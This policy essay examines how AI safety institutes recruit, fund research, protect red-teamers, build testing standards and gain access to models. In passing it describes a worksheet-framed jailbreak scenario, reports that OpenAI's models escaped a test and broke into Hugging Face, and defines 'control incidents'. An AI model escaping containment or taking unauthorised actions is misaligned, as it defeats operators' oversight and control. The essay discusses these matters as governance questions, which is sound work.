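Hiring is the quickest way for an institute to get knowledge that nobody has written down. The UK institute has recruited senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Someone who has worked at a developer knows what internal records exist and which questions a company can easily avoid answering.

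Some experts work for an institute while keeping their existing jobs. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, has led research at the UK institute while remaining a professor. In Japan, many members of the institute, including some of its leaders, work there part-time and keep their jobs in industry, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* This keeps their knowledge current, but they may have to judge products that their other employer sells.

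Secondment, in which an employer lends a member of staff for a fixed period, raises the same difficulty. A university has little to gain from an institute's verdict on a particular model. A developer has a lot to gain, and the person it lends will expect to go back. It would be sensible to let developers' secondees work on test methods and keep them away from any assessment of their employer's models or its rivals'. (Permanent staff can leave for companies too, or take their contacts into lobbying.)

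A consortium brings in many more people, each for much less time. The US centre's consortium had more than 200 members by the end of 2024, including companies, universities and civil society groups. A group that large suits work that can be done in the open, such as drafting guidance or comparing ways to measure a risk. It is poorly suited to work that requires showing members an unreleased model or a working jailbreak.

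Companies may also dominate such a group, because they can afford to send people to every meeting. Adan and colleagues suggested that the international network of institutes should admit companies only as observers, which could join particular working groups but not vote, since fuller membership might lead to real or perceived capture by industry. National consortia could use the same arrangement when members decide what counts as good practice. Company engineers could still explain what is technically possible.

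### Legal protection for people who find flaws

Somebody who tests a model's safeguards without the developer's permission has to behave much like an attacker. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued that companies' terms of use and their enforcement discourage honest research, because researchers fear losing their accounts or being sued. OpenAI had to switch off its account bans before the UK institute could test the company's safeguards properly, but a graduate student doing similar work has nobody to ask for such an exemption.

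The paper proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend the accounts of people doing that research. Because attackers might call themselves researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggested that a university or another trusted body could vet people for protected accounts, and that the legal promise would not cover anyone who used a flaw to do harm. They also said that suspended researchers should be able to appeal.

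A follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025), dealt with what happens after someone finds a flaw. Software companies have handled reports of security bugs for decades, but AI companies had no standard report form and no reliable way to warn one another, even though the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models.

Suppose a microbiologist discovers that a chatbot will explain a dangerous procedure if the request looks like a school worksheet. Under the 2025 proposal, the microbiologist would fill in a standard report giving the model and version, the date, the steps to reproduce the answer and the policy it seems to break. The developer would receive the report through a disclosure programme that covers safety problems as well as security bugs, and try to reproduce the answer. A coordination centre would pass the report to other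 developers whose models might have the same weakness. The microbiologist could publish after an agreed delay.

An AI safety institute could run that centre or receive the most serious reports from it. It could try the worksheet trick on every model it can access, ask security agencies whether the procedure is really dangerous, and check the fixes. It could also tell the microbiologist, who might otherwise hear nothing, that someone had read the report.

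Companies have adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have made the most extensive promise by signing the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, if they test responsibly, and normally not to delay publication by more than 30 business days. But this protects only evaluators the developer has accepted, whereas Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect anyone who acts in good faith.

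Several developers also pay for reports. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5's biology safeguards, but only to approved applicants who signed a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $25,000. Google's AI reward programme, launched that October, excluded jailbreaks. These programmes can find serious weaknesses, but each report goes to one company, which decides whether to tell anyone else.

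An institute could improve on this without a new law by asking every developer that signs a testing agreement to extend a safe harbour to the institute's grant-holders. This would cover dozens of research teams that a government has already checked, and would ask less of developers than a safe harbour for all researchers.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Safe harbours protect people outside a company, but institutes and outside researchers also depend on people inside it, who know which tests to ask for and which results look odd. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 showed how uncertain these insiders' position can be.

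On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The alleged reason was that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter a week later, and OpenAI defended its decision the next day.

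OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company did not say publicly which information or policies it meant.

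The researchers describe work that they considered part of their jobs. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak said he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitment to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he was careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

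Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company has a right to keep secrets, even from an evaluator it has invited in, and careless sharing could expose customers or help somebody attack its systems. An employee could also break a confidentiality rule while doing what a safety researcher should do, particularly if the rule is vague. OpenAI could settle part of the question by telling an independent person which rule each employee broke and letting that person publish a conclusion.

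The dispute could do harm even if OpenAI was right. The three wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Employees who don't know what they are allowed to say will probably be overcautious, and answer an institute's questions with whatever the lawyers have approved. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* had already reported a similar case in 2024, and the former employee Daniel Kokotajlo had told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on publishing research about the risks of highly capable AI.

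Outside research would suffer too. Korbak and Balesni were among the OpenAI researchers who reported in March 2026 that the effects of alignment midtraining tend to disappear during later training. Baines and colleagues drew on that result in a study six months later. Korbak worked at the UK institute before he joined OpenAI, so an institute may be hoping to hear from its own former staff.

The law gives limited help. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a grave danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The US centre may count as a federal authority because it is part of the federal government, but METR and the UK institute do not. Much of what an evaluator needs to hear, such as a doubt about how a test was run, also falls well short of a grave danger.

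Institutes' agreements with developers could therefore name the staff who may speak to the institute, list the subjects they may discuss without asking first, and guarantee that nobody will lose their job for an honest answer within those limits. The developer could still forbid them to hand over customers' data or model weights. Institutes should also be able to interview these employees without a manager in the room, since they are unlikely to rely on that guarantee while their manager is listening.

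### Who chooses the questions

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists two questions for the Alignment Project: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try to. These are good questions, but researchers who worry more about lost jobs or discrimination have to look elsewhere for funding. If one fund becomes the main source of money in a small field, people will start to plan their careers around its list.

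Company funding could also skew which projects are proposed and funded. OpenAI supplies about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funds, and the rules let each funder score proposals by its own criteria. A company could mark down a project likely to show that its preferred safety method fails. There is no public sign that any has done so, but applicants might avoid proposing such projects, and nobody would see the proposals they didn't write. Capacity reported that some in the industry cautioned against relying too much on foreign technology giants. They included Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, which competes with two of the funders, Amazon and Microsoft.

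Advisers and experts can have interests as well. Yoshua Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and LawZero, a non-profit he founded, received one of the project's grants. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the whole field, has authors who work for Irregular, the company whose graded cyber tests appeared earlier, and it discloses that several of its recommendations could enlarge the market for Irregular's services. In a field this small, an institute that excluded everybody with an interest would lose many of the best-informed people, so it is more practical to have them disclose their interests openly and leave the room for certain decisions.

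The usual reply is that open calls and independent selection keep funders from steering the results. The Alignment Project has some of both. Hundreds of institutions applied, and the final panel was separate from the staff who had helped improve the proposals. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the company was paying because "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Baines and colleagues' paper is stronger evidence of independence than her statement. The paper was funded by the Alignment Project, which Anthropic helps to fund, and it found weaknesses in a method on which Anthropic's own researchers had reported encouraging results.

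The alternatives to public money are also less independent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by four large developers, gave more than $5 million to 11 recipients through its AI Safety Fund, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Next Web reported that OpenAI began a fellowship in April 2026 for outside researchers to do independent safety work at the company. Without public money, more researchers would have to choose between offers like these and no funding.

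Still, one critical paper cannot show that selection was fair across 800 applications. The institute could pool companies' money and give them no part in scoring applications. Canada's approach partly addresses the narrow list of questions. Its institute uses a separate research body to fund projects that researchers propose themselves, and it also funds work that the government directs.

The Alignment Project's criteria are also biased against replication. They include originality that goes "beyond incremental improvements to existing work", which an exact repeat of somebody else's experiment would struggle to show. Yet repeating a developer's published safety result is one of the most useful things an outsider can do, and few companies will pay for it. An institute could set aside a tenth of its grants for replication, choose the results that its own advice relies on most, and publish the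 outcome whether or not the original finding holds up.

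## How do test results become shared standards that stay current?

When other teams repeat an institute's test and get the same result, people can start to rely on its method, but the method is not yet a technical standard. The institutes usually publish guidance first, which a standards organisation may develop into a standard. A legislature may then cite the standard in a law, or a buyer may cite it in a contract. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, notes that most standards are voluntary but can become binding if policymakers refer to them in regulation.

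Automated tests, in which a program or another AI model marks the answers, have gone about halfway along this route.

| Step | Who takes part | When |
|---|---|---|
| Three institutes run the same tests | US, UK and Singapore | October–November 2024 |
| The international network agrees on general principles | Its members, after talks with industry | December 2025 |
| NIST consults on draft guidance | Anyone who sends comments | Until 31 March 2026 |
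| The network publishes its own guidance | Institutes from the ten members | July 2026 |
| A standards organisation develops a standard | National delegations, often led by industry | Still to come |

The first four steps took about 20 months, and a new international standard typically takes about three more years. Legal requirements sometimes come before the earlier steps are finished. In July 2025, the EU's Code of Practice began requiring developers' tests to be valid and reproducible, a year before the network published advice on how to achieve this. The Code's broad wording let the EU act before the technical detail was ready.

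### Three joint exercises

The network's members have published three joint testing exercises, mainly to learn how to test and only secondarily to judge the models.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October–November 2024 | First results February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two for fraud and data leaks, two for cyber skills, all unnamed |
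| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests of five kinds | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud, cyberattacks |
| Languages | 14, in one test | Ten | Nine, outside the cyber tests |
| Who ran the models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with extra runs by Australia and Japan | Singapore, UK, Australia, France, South Korea, EU AI Office |

In the first exercise, three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems. Singapore's institute reported 89.9%, the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%. The American and Singaporean scores differed even though both teams had put the same worked examples in their instructions. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much they let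 the model write while reasoning. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The reading test produced a wider gap, from 73.3 for the UK to 82.7 for the US, but this time neither team had made a mistake. The American team had spent longer refining its instructions and told the model to reason step by step, so its score reflects a model given much more help. A good standard would remove differences caused by errors and require evaluators to disclose differences in how much help they gave the model.

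The second exercise tested safeguards in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. A separate AI model judged each response, and people who knew the language checked its decisions. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI judge and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. The most common reason was that a model gave a warning but then supplied the harmful information, and the judge often rated these responses safe because of the warning.

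Translation caused trouble as well. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that this copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a model that helped would have done nothing wrong there. An English test can therefore become invalid in another country even if the translation is accurate.

AI judges did even worse in the third exercise, which tested agents. The two judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The simulated computers used for the cyber tests also had faults. The two models ran into these faults in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so some of the failures may be weak evidence of the models' skill.

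One finding from the cyber tests shows how quickly guidance can go out of date. Doubling the amount of text an agent could generate on each task, from 2.5 million tokens to five million, produced almost no extra successes. The institutes warned that this might not hold for stronger models. Nine months later, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens in the UK institute's tests. A standard that set the limit at five million would have badly underestimated the model's abilities. The exercise instead recommended finding the point at which more text stops helping and setting the limit beyond it, which is still good advice.

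The members did not have equal roles. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published records and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the three. Automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The records cannot show whether the division of work caused this, but the people best placed to notice the errors had little control over the scoring. The US centre did not take part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise.

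### What the network's guidance covers

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance that the network published under its new name, includes several lessons from the exercises. Evaluators should mark answers the same way whenever they compare models, but they may adapt the instructions to each model to find out the most it can do. They should record each change and its effect on the score, and check automated marking against human judgement on a representative sample.

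The guidance is written for evaluators who use tests somebody else has written. It doesn't cover tests of safeguards or agents, studies of how much a model helps a human user, or how to interpret the results. Governments most need comparable evidence in these areas, since the institutes' most worrying findings in 2026 came from agents and jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute says agents will get particular attention in the network's next guidance.

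Starting with the easier subject was reasonable because the members had enough shared experience to agree on it. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes what the members had not settled by early 2026, including how to test complete AI systems and what evaluators should keep secret. Publishing these disagreements lets regulators see which methods are too unsettled to put in a law.

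### Fort's three routes

Fort's paper appeared shortly before the network began work. It proposed three groups that could write international standards for frontier AI and rated each on speed of response, legitimacy and expertise.

| Who would write the standards | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Testing methods and safety thresholds |
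| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Management processes, such as plans for responding to incidents |
| The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Terminology and compatibility between systems |

Fort recommended using all three routes, with the institutes taking part in each to keep the results consistent. A small group could agree on a testing method quickly and later submit it to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the IEC. Most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff to do this.

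The main weakness of the ISO route is that it is slow. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, though they can start sooner. Even at the slower of METR's two rates, the length of tasks that AI models can complete would grow about 380-fold in five years. ISO also charges for most of its standards, which makes them harder for students and small charities to use.

The first route has made the most progress since 2024. The network includes Kenya and nine of the 11 Seoul signatories, all except Germany and Italy. But it has published advice, not standards or safety thresholds. It also took 20 months to produce guidance on automated tests, which is too slow for a "high" responsiveness rating.

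The members may also be less like-minded than Fort expected. In February 2026, NIST said the US centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. China is not a member and did not take part in any of the exercises, so the network has done little to advance the second route.

### NIST's attempts to draft faster

In March 2025, NIST announced its "zero drafts" project to try to speed up the third route by giving standards committees a better starting point. NIST picks a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments and writes as complete a draft standard as possible. After further comments, it submits the text to a standards organisation, whose members can still change it.

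People can comment by email or invite NIST to a listening session, which is much cheaper than sending someone to committee meetings for years. NIST wants the project to save time and also to broaden participation, because many people who know about AI's effects have never worked on a standard.

The first zero draft, which contains templates for documenting datasets and models, came out in July 2026, 16 months after the announcement. Comments on it closed on 16 September. At the end of July, the second draft, on testing, was still an outline, and neither had gone to a standards organisation. The project's leader, Dunietz, has not claimed success, and ends the slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts* by looking forward to seeing "whether this process can speed up and broaden standards development".

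NIST has moved faster on AI agents by publishing advice directly. In January 2026 the US centre asked the public for information on securing agents, and in February it launched an initiative on agent standards. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026), the initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols that agents can use to communicate, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* page lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" among its aims, which may make other countries slower to adopt the standards.

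The most relevant result so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the US centre at NIST wrote with two security agencies, the NSA and CISA. They published it in October, less than three months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. The ten voluntary practices include keeping evidence, strengthening containment before restarting an agent, and notifying the government.

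The three agencies also defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. Unlike most of California's definition of a critical incident, this definition does not require anyone to be hurt, so it would probably cover the July break-ins. A legislature that wanted to close the gap in California's law could start from this wording.

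The agencies could work this quickly because they were writing voluntary advice and did not need a committee of companies to agree on it. But companies can ignore the advice, and critics have had less chance to find its faults. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents large developers, has argued that testing practices and tools should advance alongside longer-term standards. That seems right, as long as someone eventually turns the best advice into a standard that buyers and regulators can enforce.

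### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain have written them for decades. A standard for safety cases can specify what a good argument must contain without naming a particular test, so it does not go out of date whenever a test does.

Suppose a developer wants to sell a new model to the public and argues that it is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. Part of its safety case might look like this:

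| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot break into a defended company network without human help |
| Evidence | With its safeguards off, it failed in all 30 attempts on a test network |
| Argument | The test network is easier to attack than a real defended one, so a model that fails on it will fail on real ones too |
| Assumption | Customers cannot get much better performance from the model than the testers did |

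Setting out the argument like this makes it easier to challenge. A reviewer could object that 30 failures are compatible with a true success rate of almost one in ten. The assumption is even weaker, because somebody may release better software for running agents or spend 20 times as much on each attempt. So a case that was sound at release could be wrong two months later, even if nobody has changed the model.

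*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes a system for keeping safety cases up to date. It borrows from work on self-driving vehicles, where engineers choose measurable indicators of whether a safety argument still holds. Software links each indicator to the part of the case that depends on it, so when a measurement crosses its limit, the developer knows which claims to review.

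In the hacking example, the developer could repeat the test every month with the best publicly available agent software and a larger budget. It would decide in advance to start a review if the model gets more than halfway through the attack. After the review, it might add a safeguard, restrict access, or conclude that the original claim still holds. An institute could also run this check, and it would often hear about new techniques first because it tests several companies' models.

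With a fixed annual review, better agent software released in February might not affect the safety case until the following January. The developer would also have to review arguments that were unaffected by any change. A dynamic case focuses the review on the parts that have changed. But a fixed date is easier to enforce, because anyone can see whether the developer has missed it, while only the developer may know that an indicator has crossed its limit.

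Monitoring also works only for assumptions that somebody has thought of and can measure. Before July 2026, a developer might not have listed "the model will stay inside the test environment" as an assumption. Companies could also set their limits so high that no review ever starts, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people are using their copies. It is probably best to combine indicators that trigger an early review with a full review at least once a year to look for assumptions that nobody wrote down. An institute should see the limits before release and receive the measurements afterwards.

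### The cost of frequent revision

Standards that change often can be hard for small organisations to keep up with. In less than four weeks in autumn 2026, NIST published four documents: the incident practices, issued jointly with its partner agencies; a post on managing agents' identities (Booth 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*); a report on a workshop about AI incidents (NIST 2026, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*); and a draft classification of attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December (NIST 2026). A large developer can assign a team to read all of this, but an outside evaluator with five employees has to interrupt its testing to do so.

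Suppose a committee revises a standard four times a year, and each revision takes ten working days to read and put into practice. Those 40 days are nearly 4% of a five-person firm's annual working time, but less than 0.04% for a company with 500 employees. The large company may also steer the next revision towards methods it already uses by sending staff to every meeting. Frequent revision could then reduce the number of independent evaluators, which would defeat much of its purpose.

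Compliance also becomes harder to judge. If a hospital's contract requires a supplier to follow "current best practice", and the guidance changes between the test and the delivery, both sides can claim to be right. A regulator trying to prove a breach has the same problem.

A standard can stay current partly by keeping a stable core and putting the material that changes in annexes. The core would include requirements such as recording the model version, disclosing how much help the model had, and checking automated marking against human judgement. The annexes would name particular tests and settings, and a small technical group could revise them every few months. Most firms would need to study only the annexes that apply to their work.

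Numbered versions would settle many disputes about compliance. The agencies labelled their incident practices version 1.0, and NIST includes the edition year in the number of its draft on attacks. Contracts and published test results can cite the version that applies. A transition period of perhaps six months would let firms finish work begun under the old version. When a test changes, institutes could run the old and new versions on the same few models so that readers can compare scores from before and after.

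Transition periods should have an exception for serious faults. If an institute finds that a test has been passing dangerous models, evaluators should stop relying on it at once, even if that disrupts contracts. Such corrections will be easier to accept if they are rare and the institute publishes its reasons.

Small organisations also need a practical way to influence the revisions. Written comments and remote meetings help, and institutes could pay independent evaluators and university researchers for the days they spend drafting. This would improve the standards. Reviewers in Canada, for example, noticed that *The Waste Land* was out of copyright there.

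## Should cooperation be voluntary or required by law?

A shared standard describes how to test a model, but it doesn't require a developer to provide access to it. In Britain and the United States, an institute's access still depends on goodwill and on agreements that developers can end. Some people want to keep access voluntary, with institutes as technical partners that have no legal powers. Others want an institute to become a regulator that can delay or stop a release. A compromise would guarantee the institute's access by law and leave a different public body to punish companies.

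The disagreement is partly about whether companies would tell a regulator less than they tell a partner. It is also about who should bear the risk while nobody knows how dangerous a new model is.

### A partner without powers

The Tony Blair Institute argued in its 2024 paper that the UK's AI Safety Institute should be independent by law but should not regulate. It compared the safety institute with NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which measure things and leave enforcement to others. In its view, companies work with the safety institute because they trust it as a technical body, and regulatory powers would undermine that trust.

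The argument for voluntary cooperation assumes that the most useful information is what companies volunteer. In 2025 Anthropic gave government testers a record of its safeguards' known weaknesses, and OpenAI's staff met with the UK institute's staff about once a week. If the institute could fine a company for those weaknesses, the company's lawyers would probably want to review the record before sharing it, and formal letters might replace the weekly meetings.

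Another argument for voluntary cooperation is that it may help institutes recruit researchers. Those who could earn more at a developer may join an institute for the research, and fewer might join if the job included inspections, penalty notices and appeals. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK institute with bringing top technical people into government even though it pays less than private companies. That fits the argument but doesn't show that they would leave if the institute gained legal powers. An institute could also hire other people to do the enforcement.

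The Tony Blair Institute wanted some duties on developers to be legally binding and included them in its proposed bill, but it objected to giving the AI safety institute the power to punish.

### A regulator that can stop a release

The campaign group ControlAI wants to make the UK institute a regulator that issues three kinds of licence. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* cites warnings that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and points out that companies' promises to restrict dangerous development are still voluntary. If the warnings are right, a company that profits from a model should not make the final decision on whether it is safe enough.

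| Licence | Who would need it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers that want to train a model above 10²⁵ operations | A detailed plan for reducing risks, including how to shut the system down |
| Compute | Cloud companies and data centres with a capacity above 10¹⁷ operations per second | Tracking their hardware and checking who their customers are |
| Application | Businesses that build on a licensed model | Automatic approval unless they make the model significantly more capable |

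A new AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a company to shut down a model or an application. Some capabilities would be illegal no matter how little compute a model used. These capabilities include surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping from a test environment and improving other AI systems.

The compute licence would cover many facilities that could not train a frontier model on their own in any reasonable time. A data centre at the threshold of 10¹⁷ operations per second would need more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Training a model with that much compute in 100 days would take about 12 times the capacity, although a developer could combine several facilities to reach it.

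The ban on AI that improves AI would cause more trouble, because leading companies already use their models to build the next ones. The regulator would immediately have to act against all of them or ignore its own rule. ControlAI might welcome action against all of them, since it wants to prevent superintelligent AI. But that is an argument for prohibiting a kind of research. A prohibition would need the support of the countries where the research takes place, so giving a British testing body the power to issue licences would not be enough.

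Support for legal powers is growing in Parliament. In June, a peer asked whether the government would let the institute delay a launch. After OpenAI's models later broke into Hugging Face, a committee asked ministers in a letter on the UK Parliament website whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked Burnham to back MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

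In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI, including "Lack of statutory powers for model access" and "Power to stop". Treating these two separately makes sense, because a government could fill either one without the other.

### Access by law, with enforcement elsewhere

Britain already separates advice from punishment on health data. The National Data Guardian is legally independent of the health department and publishes guidance, while the Information Commissioner's Office has the regulatory powers. The Tony Blair Institute suggested the National Data Guardian as a model for the UK's AI safety institute.

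For frontier AI, a law could require developers to give the institute access to each new model, including a version without safeguards, a fixed number of days before release. The institute would test the model and report its findings. If a developer refused access or supplied the wrong version, a separate regulator would investigate and impose any fine.

A legal requirement to cooperate would mean that the most careless developer could no longer decline, as it can under a voluntary system. Some fear of punishment would remain, since engineers would know that the institute could pass on what they told it. The law could limit this fear by letting the institute report a refusal, a false statement or an immediate danger, and keeping everything else out of penalty proceedings. Companies would then have less reason to hide a weakness they had already found.

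A law can more easily require a developer to hand over a model than make its engineers helpful, so weekly meetings and early warnings would still depend on goodwill. The legal duty would therefore work best as a minimum, with the existing agreements continuing on top of it.

The separate regulator would also need people who understand the evidence. By 2024 the British government had allocated £400 million to the institute up to the end of the decade, but only £10 million to start building AI skills in existing regulators. A regulator with so little expertise might have to accept the institute's view or the company's without being able to judge between them.

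Since August, the European Commission has been able both to demand access to a model and to fine its developer. It is too early to tell whether companies now share less with its AI Office than they did before.

### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, on 1 September 2026. Only approved partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, could use it. Eight days later ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had declined to give the UK institute the model for testing, although it had given access to similar American organisations. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

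In the Commons soon afterwards, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about the missing model, and Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report the next day. An American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

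That seems to conflict with what happened in June, when the UK institute tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch. American agencies may have finished their own tests even earlier, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

It is also unclear how much of the decision was Anthropic's. The company said at launch that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to expand access at home and abroad. This suggests the government was involved from the start. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing their models, whereas Politico described a request. The difference matters because a company can refuse a request, at least in law.

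On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had privately lobbied for this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. By then, 40 days had passed since the launch of Mythos 5.1.

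Access seems to have recovered since then. By 1 December the institute had published its tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their cyber safeguards off, and it needed OpenAI's help to run those tests.

### Which design would have prevented the gap?

Britain had the first design in September, and it did not prevent the gap. But the dispute does not show that companies withhold models from partners they trust. Neither the UK institute nor the US centre can punish a developer, yet Anthropic treated British and American testers differently. The obvious reason is that the American government objected to sharing and could do Anthropic much more harm than Britain could. Trust between a company and an institute is of little use when a third party has more influence over the company than the institute does.

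A British regulator with power over releases would probably not have done better. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so Britain had no release to stop. The regulator could have threatened Anthropic's other products instead, for example by allowing it to sell Fable 5 in Britain only if it gave early access to every new model. Anthropic would then have had to choose between the two governments. Its headquarters, most of its staff and its largest customers are in the United States, so it would probably have obeyed the American government and accepted a fine or withdrawn from Britain.

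| Design | British claim on Mythos 5.1 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Partner without powers | None | The company, or its government, can say no |
| Regulator that can stop a release | Weak, since Anthropic was not selling the model in Britain | Threatening other products might drive the company out |
| Access guaranteed by law | A right to the model, but only if the law covered models not sold in Britain | American export controls could forbid the transfer |

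A legal right of access would have faced the same conflict, but it might have changed how the dispute went. An informal request is enough to stop a company from sharing a model it has no duty to share. If British law had required Anthropic to share the model, Anthropic could have told the White House that it needed a formal order before it could refuse Britain. The administration might have issued one, since it had used export controls against Anthropic in June. But a formal order against an ally's safety testers is harder to keep quiet and defend than a request. A right of access could have made the gap less likely, and at least would have made it public sooner.

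The most direct remedy would have been an agreement between the two governments. Their institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access, but that did not stop the White House from putting American agencies first. A new agreement could let American agencies start first but set a date by which British testers get the model, even if the American tests are unfinished.

The date matters because testing time before a release is short. The US framework, described below, provides for access up to 30 days before a launch. If a developer hands over a model 30 days ahead and American agencies use all 30, a foreign institute that has to wait for them gets the model on launch day, too late for its findings to strengthen safeguards before release. If the Americans' head start were limited to ten days, the foreign institute would have 20 days left.

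The White House's wish to go first is understandable, because a model that can find unknown software flaws is useful to attackers, and a government will want to repair its own systems before more people have access. But Britain had a similar interest in protecting its hospitals and banks, and the UK institute could have helped find weaknesses in the model's safeguards. The Tony Blair Institute warned in 2024 against describing the UK institute's role only in terms of national security. That warning looks sensible now, because governments are used to putting their own agencies first in security matters.

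Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the UK institute should depend less on early access. They want it to support British firms that evaluate AI and to develop ways of verifying what AI companies and agents do. This would give the institute useful work if access were interrupted again, but it wouldn't fully replace early access, because a method for testing agents soon goes out of date if the people developing it never see the newest agents.

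### America's voluntary framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that calls for a "voluntary framework" to test advanced models and states that it creates no licensing requirement. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and that the government invites companies to take part.

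Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for 19 days, until 1 July. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners and do not normally stop a company from selling to Americans. These controls stopped sales to Americans only because Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign.

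The government's power over the models therefore depended on a gap in Anthropic's records. A developer that checked every customer's nationality could have kept selling to Americans, even though American criminals can misuse a model as easily as foreign criminals can. Export controls are a poor way to stop the release of a dangerous model.

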